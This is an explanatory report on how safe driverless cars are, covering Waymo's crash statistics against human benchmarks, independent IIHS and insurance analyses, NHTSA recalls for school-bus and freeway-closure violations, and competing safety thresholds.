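If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below F, the cars must drive so far that a system with exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of avoiding a death:

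(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

At the human rate of F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

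At the 2013 rate, 270 million miles would bring about 2.9 deaths, so one death or five could easily be luck. Injuries are much more informative. Kalra and Paddock give a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or about 208 in 270 million. If a fleet had only half as many, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. By the same formula, fewer than four million miles without an injury would show a rate below the human one.

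### Waymo's record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are derived from Waymo's published rates and differences. The 95% intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human rate is exact.

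| Worst outcome in the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Rates per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 and 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 and 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 and 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. At least one crash involving a Waymo was fatal. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle.

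The number of serious crashes is a rough upper limit on the number of fatal ones. Human-driven vehicles in Waymo's first four cities are involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, excluding freeways, according to police data used in the independent study. This is higher than 1.09 partly because each crash counts once for every vehicle in it. At that rate, 271 million miles would bring about six fatal crashes. Even if all three of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal, that would be half the expected number, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having three or fewer. The upper limit could also rise, because Waymo classifies serious crashes from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" until it obtains the report.

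The reduction in injury crashes varies a great deal by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at a junction | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 12 | 68 | 82% |
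| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 23 | 55 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 8 | 43 | 82% |

Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A careful driver can avoid running a red light but can do much less to prevent being hit from behind.

### Matching roads and cities

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, compares crash rates over Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles with those of human drivers. The human crash rates come from police reports and official mileage estimates. They cover only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, which excludes freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

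Human crash rates differ widely between cities. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco contributes less than a third of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, so an error in its benchmark would have a large effect on the total. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 73% instead of 82%.

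Some differences remain. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the official mileage data are annual averages that cannot be split by time of day. None of the five areas gets much snow. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. According to a figure cited by Kalra and Paddock, 41% of fatal crashes involve alcohol. If the share were as high for injury crashes, which is probably an overestimate, and drunk drivers covered hardly any of the miles, sober drivers would have about 2.2 injury crashes per million miles, still more than three times Waymo's rate.

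### Counting the same crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025, they had to report even the lightest contact. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed either vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely report such minor collisions to the police, so comparing all reported crashes would make driverless cars look far worse than they are.

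Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, but people fail to report some injury crashes too. NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably understates its advantage there.

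Comparisons can also mislead if they count crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for driverless cars. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A company counts a crash whenever one of its own cars is involved, so the fair human figure is one per 100 miles. The mistake is easy to make with national statistics. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

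Towing is another poor guide to crash severity. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined 2,450 crashes from all the companies that report to NHTSA. In 791 of them only the automated vehicle was towed, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Operators often tow a car because it cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight.

### An independent recount

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has tested Waymo's result with a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, took the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes on private property and crashes that happened while a human was in control. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, assuming in doubtful cases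 that one would have.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Their crash rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure, although Teoh and colleagues did not correct for unreported human crashes.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, based on two crashes. The human figures for San Francisco cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo drove mainly in the city, where streets are denser, so the 35% may be too low. However, that figure also includes minor crashes, for which Waymo's advantage seems to be smaller. For injury crashes in San Francisco, the reduction in the same study was about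 76%.

Teoh and colleagues judged 159 of Waymo's 736 crashes reportable. They consider this count conservative because many of the 159 had no recorded police involvement. But the police were also involved in 16% of the crashes judged not reportable, and overall they attended or investigated about 180 of the 736. If the same percentages apply to Waymo's driverless crashes, counting only crashes with police involvement gives a reduction of about 59% instead of 68%. The police may, however, take more interest in a minor crash if one of the cars has no driver.

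The study's funding and method are independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash descriptions, and such descriptions can favour the company. When Jang had a language model read them, the model identified the automated vehicle as the one that struck the other in only 7 of the 26 cases where the recorded point of contact showed this. Jang therefore relied on the recorded contact points to determine which vehicle struck the other.

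### Fault and insurance claims

Waymo counts every crash in which its car makes contact, regardless of who was to blame, so its total includes crashes in which a human driver hits a stationary Waymo. The total for human drivers likewise includes crashes in which a stationary human-driven car is hit.

The evidence suggests that driverless cars cause only a small share of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. It ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Jang found a similar pattern without using mileage. In rear-end crashes serious enough to involve an injury, a tow or an airbag, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. With Waymo excluded, the figure was 14 per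 100, though with a wide interval of 0 to 45.

One objection to these figures is that a car that brakes abruptly may cause rear-end collisions without being legally at fault. If this effect were large, Waymo's cars should be hit from behind more often than human-driven cars. In the IIHS study they were hit 40% less often, though the interval runs from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase. Abrupt braking may still cause some of these crashes, which could partly explain why the reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes than for crashes at junctions.

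Liability insurance claims measure blame more directly, because other people claim against a driver's insurer when they hold that driver responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims, according to Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes the second, which covered 25.3 million miles.

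| Compared with | Fewer property-damage claims | Fewer injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven cars | 88% | 92% |
| The newest human-driven cars | 86% | 90% |

The second row is evidence against the objection that Waymo benefits mainly from running new cars with modern safety equipment. Claims data are imperfect, since someone may not claim for a small dent and a large company may settle differently from a private driver. But police reports have different weaknesses, so it is reassuring that the two kinds of data agree.

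### Empty cars

In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so nobody inside them could be hurt. Crashes with an empty car damaged only property 81% of the time, compared with 55% for crashes with passengers.

Jang measured this effect for the more serious crashes. Someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. That 42% applies to how severe crashes are once they happen, not to Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes. If crashes of empty Waymo cars in the IIHS study had injured people as often as crashes of occupied ones, the reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 74% instead of 81%.

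Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer. Empty cars also benefit public health, as long as they replace journeys with a driver on board. But Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could reduce or reverse the benefit by adding traffic. At Waymo's published rates, replacing one human-driven mile with a Waymo mile prevents as many injury crashes as about 4.6 additional Waymo miles would cause.

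### New software and new places

Pooling all the miles since the service began gives more precise estimates but combines many versions of the software. Waymo's *From the road* (2026), which covers 220 million miles up to March, reports reductions of 94% in serious injuries and 82% in both airbag deployments and other injuries. Three months later the figures were almost the same. This similarity is weaker evidence of steady performance than it seems, because if the injury rate had doubled over the latest 51 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

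Results for separate years would reveal such a change sooner. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate was 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, when its cars drove more than four times as far. The improvement could be partly luck, because the 2023 figure is based on 16 crashes, but there is no sign that rapid growth made the cars more dangerous.

A good record also supports only limited conclusions about the future. Lorenzo Strigini, in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a discussion among safety engineers, notes that the argument from miles depends on the system and its pattern of use staying the same. Another message in the same discussion points out that most types of airliner turn out to have few accidents, but the regulator has to decide in advance whether a new type will be an exception. Similarly, Waymo's miles on dry city streets are only indirect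 evidence of how safe its cars are on freeways or in snow.

### The strongest arguments on each side

Sceptics can point out that Waymo chose most of the benchmarks, supplied the mileage and wrote the descriptions of its own crashes. Deaths, which matter most to the public, are too rare to measure. Crash rates also leave out harm done without a collision, such as when a stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes during San Francisco's power cut.

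Waymo's researchers can reply that these problems would reverse the result for injuries only if the estimated human injury rate were more than 5.6 times too high. Waymo's rate is 55% lower even in a comparison deliberately biased against it. Its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles include every alleged minor injury, whereas the human rate of 1.49 in the IIHS study covers whole urban areas and includes only injuries in police reports. Waymo also publishes the identity of each crash and the number of miles it drove in each location, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

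Waymo has the better case on injuries, but the sceptics are right about deaths and about the evidence depending on one company's willingness to publish. IIHS president David Harkey accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but considers the present data system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

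### Other driverless operators

American companies must report crashes but not miles driven. A crash count is of little use without mileage, since a company with ten crashes may have driven one million miles or a hundred million.

| Operator | What the evidence allows |
|---|---|
| Waymo | Crash rates by city, severity and type |
| Cruise, closed | An early crash rate for San Francisco, worse than human drivers |
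| Zoox | Crash counts, but no rate |
| Tesla | Crash reports for its robotaxis, but no comparable rate |
| Chinese operators | No rate from American data for their driving in China |

Waymo's results do not automatically apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco with Uber drivers, using mileage that California required the two companies to report. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the Uber drivers over about a million miles. Cruise had significantly more over about 750,000 miles, both in its pilot and in its later commercial service. These counts include minor collisions, and the distances are short.

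Teoh and colleagues found ten crashes of Zoox vehicles that people might have reported to the police, none during driverless operation. Their data end before Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the car. Chinese companies such as Baidu and Pony.ai operate large services, but NHTSA's reporting order does not apply in China. A fair comparison would require these companies' driverless miles, their crashes by severity and the crash rates of human drivers on the same streets.

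Jang compares types of crash instead of crash rates, so the comparison can include every company that reports to NHTSA. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definition of a reportable crash. But a company with an unusually small share of these crashes could still crash twice as often as people do. Although the comparison includes every reporting company, Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes and Cruise for most of the rest.

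### Why supervised miles are different

Customers of Tesla and other carmakers drive enormous distances with driver assistance. Their crash rates reflect the combined performance of the system and the person supervising it, so they don't show how safe the system would be without a driver. If the driver corrects 99% of the mistakes that would otherwise cause a crash, the system would crash 100 times as often unsupervised.

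Supervision can also introduce mistakes. IIHS notes that monitoring a car is monotonous and makes people less attentive, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A resulting crash may be better evidence of how the driver and the software share the work than of how the software would perform alone.

Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, often on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile than on city streets. They may switch it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, so the most difficult miles count as human driving. Comparing the remaining miles with a national average for all cars and roads would make the system look safer even if it added nothing to safety.

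Espeland (2026) explains in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* that NHTSA's order covers both kinds of system. But NHTSA presents its analysis of the resulting crash reports as descriptive statistics and makes no safety claims from them. To learn how a supervised system would drive alone, engineers would have to simulate what would have happened without the driver's interventions, as Waymo does when its test drivers intervene.

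## What do investigations and recalls reveal about the remaining failures?

Investigations and recalls show that driverless cars still break temporary or unusual traffic rules, sometimes after detecting the reason to stop. Waymo's cars have stopped for school buses and then driven past them, and have entered freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Software updates addressed particular causes, but similar violations continued. NHTSA found that most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo's fix. Few of these violations caused a crash, so crash rates hardly reflect them.

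For a driverless fleet, a recall is mainly a formal notice to NHTSA that describes a safety defect and its remedy. The cars usually stay in service and receive new software.

### Failures with a person at the wheel

In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then roughly 100 metres away and needed less than 40 metres to stop. But the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions whenever the label changed. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

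The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms. The employee who was supposed to supervise the car was looking at a phone. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber later removed the delay.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, also depends on a supervising driver. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether the system can detect poor visibility and respond appropriately, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million Teslas. A driver can compensate for a camera impaired by glare, but may not realise there is a problem unless the car gives a warning. Like other evidence from supervised driving, the investigation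 provides little evidence about cars with no driver.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car in Atlanta that approached a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm.

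Waymo gave the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path.

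| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet receives the August release |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records the first known incident |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report about Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix without waiting for its next regular release |
| 5–17 November | All affected cars receive the fix |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
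| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

The fix stopped the software from prioritizing the need to keep out of the way over the duty to wait for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions related to the fault.

The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off times. Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would do so, in the 24 November email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Waymo considered its software fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

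The Austin incident in January had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. Even if the November fix worked as intended, it could not have prevented this, because it addressed the car's own decision-making, not wrong answers from remote staff.

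Five human drivers committed the same violation by passing the bus during that stop. But the Waymo car had made the right decision before it requested advice, and the request made the outcome worse.

### Did the fix work?

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a manufacturer's remedy was good enough. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found the remedy failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

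NHTSA's statement that most of the Waymo school bus incidents it counted came after the software fix is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the query opened almost a year after the fix. Suppose NHTSA had counted 20 incidents before the fix and 30 in the 50 weeks after it. The average would have fallen from 2.2 incidents a week to 0.6. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the actual total is hidden in the public filing.

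The improvement may have been smaller, though. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). If all 30 later incidents in the example had happened by the end of March, they would average 1.6 a week, which is not much better than before. The lack of citations since then is encouraging, but police do not witness every violation.

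News reports on the query also repeated Austin's figure of 19 violations. Topka's email shows that the district had already counted 19 in November 2025, so the figure is not evidence of what happened during 2026.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

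According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The remedy improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways nine days later.

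New incidents began within about three months. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. The eight probably include the entry of three cars into a construction closure on Route 101, which *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates to 5 November.

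Another car came upon a "traffic break" on Interstate 280, in which police vehicles weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The car tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. The June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so the improvement would not necessarily help on an otherwise open road.

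On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets. It filed a new recall for closed lanes on 19 November but had no final remedy by the end of the month, so its cars stayed off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the construction zone entries.

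### Police hand signals

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day because its cars might stop for a hand signal but not stay stopped. The recall followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer directing traffic but then lost sight of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

An officer's order to stop still applies when a van passes between the officer and the car. Software that keeps a hidden pedestrian's track for a fraction of a second therefore needs to store instructions differently, keeping them until somebody cancels them. It also needs a way to recover if the officer walks away without giving another signal. Otherwise the car could block the junction indefinitely, much as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

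The recall covers software versions older than the 17 September release, according to 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report. Waymo finished the update on 6 November. If the September release contained the correction, the correction took seven weeks to reach every car, compared with 12 days for the school-bus fix.

### Why the vehicle counts differ

The filings give different numbers of vehicles because they cover different dates, versions of the driving system and types of operation. One filing concerns a crash near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo car injured a child. NHTSA (2026) is investigating the crash separately from the school-bus violations.

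| Filing | Vehicles | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| First school-bus investigation, October 2025 | About 2,000 | Estimate for the fifth-generation system |
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth-generation driverless cars with the faulty software |
| Santa Monica investigation, January 2026 | About 3,067 | Estimate for the fifth-generation system |
| Flooded-road recall, May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth- and sixth-generation driverless cars |
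| Construction-zone recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars able to drive on freeways without a driver |
| School-bus query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Cars whose earlier fix NHTSA is reviewing |
| Closed-lane and hand-signal recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth- and sixth-generation cars, apparently the whole driverless fleet |

The June recall covers fewer types of car than the May recall but more cars in total, probably because the fleet grew in between. The query covers 172 fewer cars than the original school-bus recall. Waymo may have retired those cars, but the published figures do not explain the difference.

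The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that the November recalls cover 3,871 vehicles. That number is probably the June figure, carried over by mistake. St-Pierre's statement that the query covers nearly three-quarters of Waymo's own vehicles also fits a fleet of 3,871, but the share is about 65% for a fleet of 4,488.

These numbers do not measure how many cars malfunctioned. The June recall lists 13 incidents but covers 3,871 cars because all of the cars had the same software defect.

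### What the failures have in common

Many of the failures came from a conflict between two reasonable aims. In the school-bus fault, waiting for the bus conflicted with keeping out of its way, and some cars entered construction zones to avoid other hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a similar case from April 2026, in which an empty Waymo car detected potentially impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. The car had already detected the water, so a better detector would not have helped. Like the Cruise crash, this was a failure of safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

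These conflicts are hard to test for because each part may work well alone. Waymo's cars had the feature for keeping out of the way before August 2025, and it caused no known trouble around school buses until engineers changed the prediction software. A test that checked only whether the new predictions were more accurate could have missed the effect on a stationary car beside a bus.

These failures also commonly involve temporary traffic rules. Cones, a stop arm or a police car can override the lane markings and the map within seconds. Planned roadworks are easier to handle because the company can get the dates in advance and keep its cars away, whereas it gets no notice of a traffic break.

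Self-driving cars also have to decide whose gestures to obey. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes driving as social behaviour as well as a set of rules, and asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. Obeying everyone would make the car easy to misuse, but if it demanded proof of authority it would ignore a passer-by warning of a crash. One sensible compromise is to accept a signal to stop from almost anyone but require stronger evidence before following a signal to go.

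The fixes failed to generalise partly because they addressed the cause of the last incident. For school buses, engineers could instead test whether the car stays still until the lights go off and the stop arm retracts, while varying what might prompt it to move, such as a driver honking behind it, a wrong answer from remote staff or a bus that seems to be waiting for the car. The car in the Austin incident would have failed this test, although the incident had nothing to do with the original fault. Such a strict rule would sometimes leave a car waiting beside a broken-down bus, but the only harm is usually a delay.

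### How a low crash rate can hide a repeated violation

Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, so they covered roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks when the faulty release was in wide use. At the company's published injury rates, Waymo's cars would have about 12 injury crashes over that distance, compared with 68 for human drivers. The illegal passes did not add to Waymo's total because the cars hit no one. If one had injured a child, the total would have risen only to 13, and Waymo would still have looked far safer than human drivers.

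The danger is easier to see as a failure rate per encounter. If a car meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles, the fleet would have met 3,600 in those nine weeks. The Austin and Atlanta school districts reported a combined 25 violations, which would be a failure rate of 0.7%. Judging that rate requires comparing it with how often human drivers pass the same kinds of stopped bus. Waymo's Safety Board looked at human rates before deciding on the recall, but the filing does not give them.

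The risk also grows with the size of the fleet. If each illegal pass had a one in 1,000 chance of hitting a child, the chance of hitting at least one child in 25 passes would be 2.5%. Waymo reportedly plans a fleet of 20,000 cars, about 6.5 times as many as in the school-bus recall. Over the same nine weeks, the same fault in that fleet would lead to about 163 illegal passes and a 15% chance of hitting at least one child.

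Shared software also makes incidents cluster. Five Waymo cars drove into roadworks in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so in the Bay Area on another. In its first school-bus notice, NHTSA reasoned that, given the fleet's mileage, similar incidents had very likely happened before the one in Atlanta. A single unusual violation by a driverless car therefore deserves more attention than one by a human driver.

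### Is oversight working, or is the public testing the product?

The recalls partly support the view that oversight works. Waymo found the first known school-bus incident through its own monitoring, and every affected car had new software eight weeks later, whereas in an ordinary recall many owners never bring their cars in for repair. California barred Waymo from freeways six days after the entries on Route 101. The filings are also public, so outsiders can compare the company's promises with how its cars later behaved.

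Critics can reply that children getting off a bus never agreed to take part in a test, and that people outside the companies discovered much of what went wrong. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation because of a media report, and a school district documented most of the known violations. Waymo had finished installing both the school-bus and hand-signal fixes before it filed the recalls, so no one could use the filings to question the fixes beforehand.

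The critics are right that public roads serve as the final test for rare situations, and this will remain partly true of any driverless service. But a company has much less justification to keep sending cars into a situation they have already failed in when it could easily avoid that situation.

Waymo has been inconsistent about restricting its service after failures. On the day of the flooded-road incident, it barred its cars from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It also took them off freeways after the May incidents. But it kept driving around Austin's school buses at pick-up and drop-off times, relying on a software fix whose limits became clear in January. A pause during those hours would have inconvenienced passengers, but it would have protected children while engineers checked whether the fix worked.

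New California rules, approved in April 2026, let police cite the company that owns a driverless car for traffic violations, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Such an order could keep cars away from a closure or traffic break if officials have time to send it.

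The remaining gap is in checking whether fixes work. Waymo itself decided when its cars were ready to return to freeways in June, and NHTSA began its formal review of the school-bus fix almost a year after Waymo installed it. In California, Waymo must now satisfy the DMV before using freeways again. In its other freeway markets the pause was voluntary, so the company can largely decide when the next fix is good enough.

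## How safe is safe enough, and how do developers argue that they have reached it?

Regulators and developers have not agreed on a number for how safe a driverless car must be. The UN rules of June 2026 require the car both to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Developers use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to argue that they have met such thresholds. A good safety case exposes the assumptions behind a decision to deploy. But developers write their own safety cases and often review them too. There is also little direct evidence that the proposed safeguards make driverless cars safer.

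### Four thresholds

The simplest threshold is that the car should be safer than an average human driver, which engineers call positive risk balance. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted it in 2017, and the German car industry has treated it as a guiding principle since, according to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). People usually apply it to deaths, but *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends including injuries and perhaps property damage.

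A stricter comparison is with a competent and careful driver, who is never drunk or looking at a phone. A third threshold, from British safety law, requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The developer has to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

The fourth is the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts, so engineers still have to find out what society accepts.

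The same car can meet one of these thresholds and fail another. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, imagines robotaxis whose passengers never die but which triple the risk to pedestrians (Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*). The table applies his example to American road deaths, assuming that robotaxis replace all human driving and that only pedestrians die.

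| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7,522 | 22,566 |
| Everyone else | About 32,500 | 0 |
| Total | About 40,000 | 22,566 |

| Threshold | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | Pass | Total deaths fall by 44% |
| Competent and careful driver | Almost certainly fail | A careful driver would kill fewer pedestrians than average, not three times as many |
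| As low as reasonably practicable | Depends on the remedies | The cars fail if an affordable measure would save many pedestrians |
| No unreasonable risk | Probably fail | The added danger falls on one identifiable group |

Suppose a better night camera would cost $200 per car and prevent 5,000 pedestrian deaths a year. Fitting it to 280 million cars would cost a one-time $56 billion. If a regulator valued each prevented death at $13 million, the benefit would be $65 billion in the first year, so cars without the camera would fail the ALARP test.

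*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* lists other principles that engineers can use under ISO 21448. One is minimum endogenous mortality, which limits how much a new technology may add to people's risk of death. Railway engineers often set the limit at one death per 100,000 people a year. The imaginary robotaxis would cause deaths at more than six times that rate, but today's human drivers cause them at about twelve times that rate, so the limit is difficult to apply to road traffic.

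Even the comparison with an average driver needs a carefully chosen baseline. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on its safest. They also warn of a "risk subsidy", in which other safety equipment offsets risk added by the driving software. For example, driverless cars might crash 10% less than the average car only because they all have automatic emergency braking. If the same cars would crash even less with a human driver, the driving software makes them more dangerous.

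The public may want a much larger margin. In a 2018 study that Koopman and Widen cite, people would tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but found the risk broadly acceptable only when the cars were about 100 times as safe. Waymo's injury-crash record would meet the first threshold but not the second.

### Interpreting "competent and careful"

The UN rules set general requirements, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but no numerical performance threshold, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley. The draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept for comparison. Manufacturers may compare the car with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or combine methods, and the guidance does not treat any one approach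 as better. Manufacturers must also take account of national differences.

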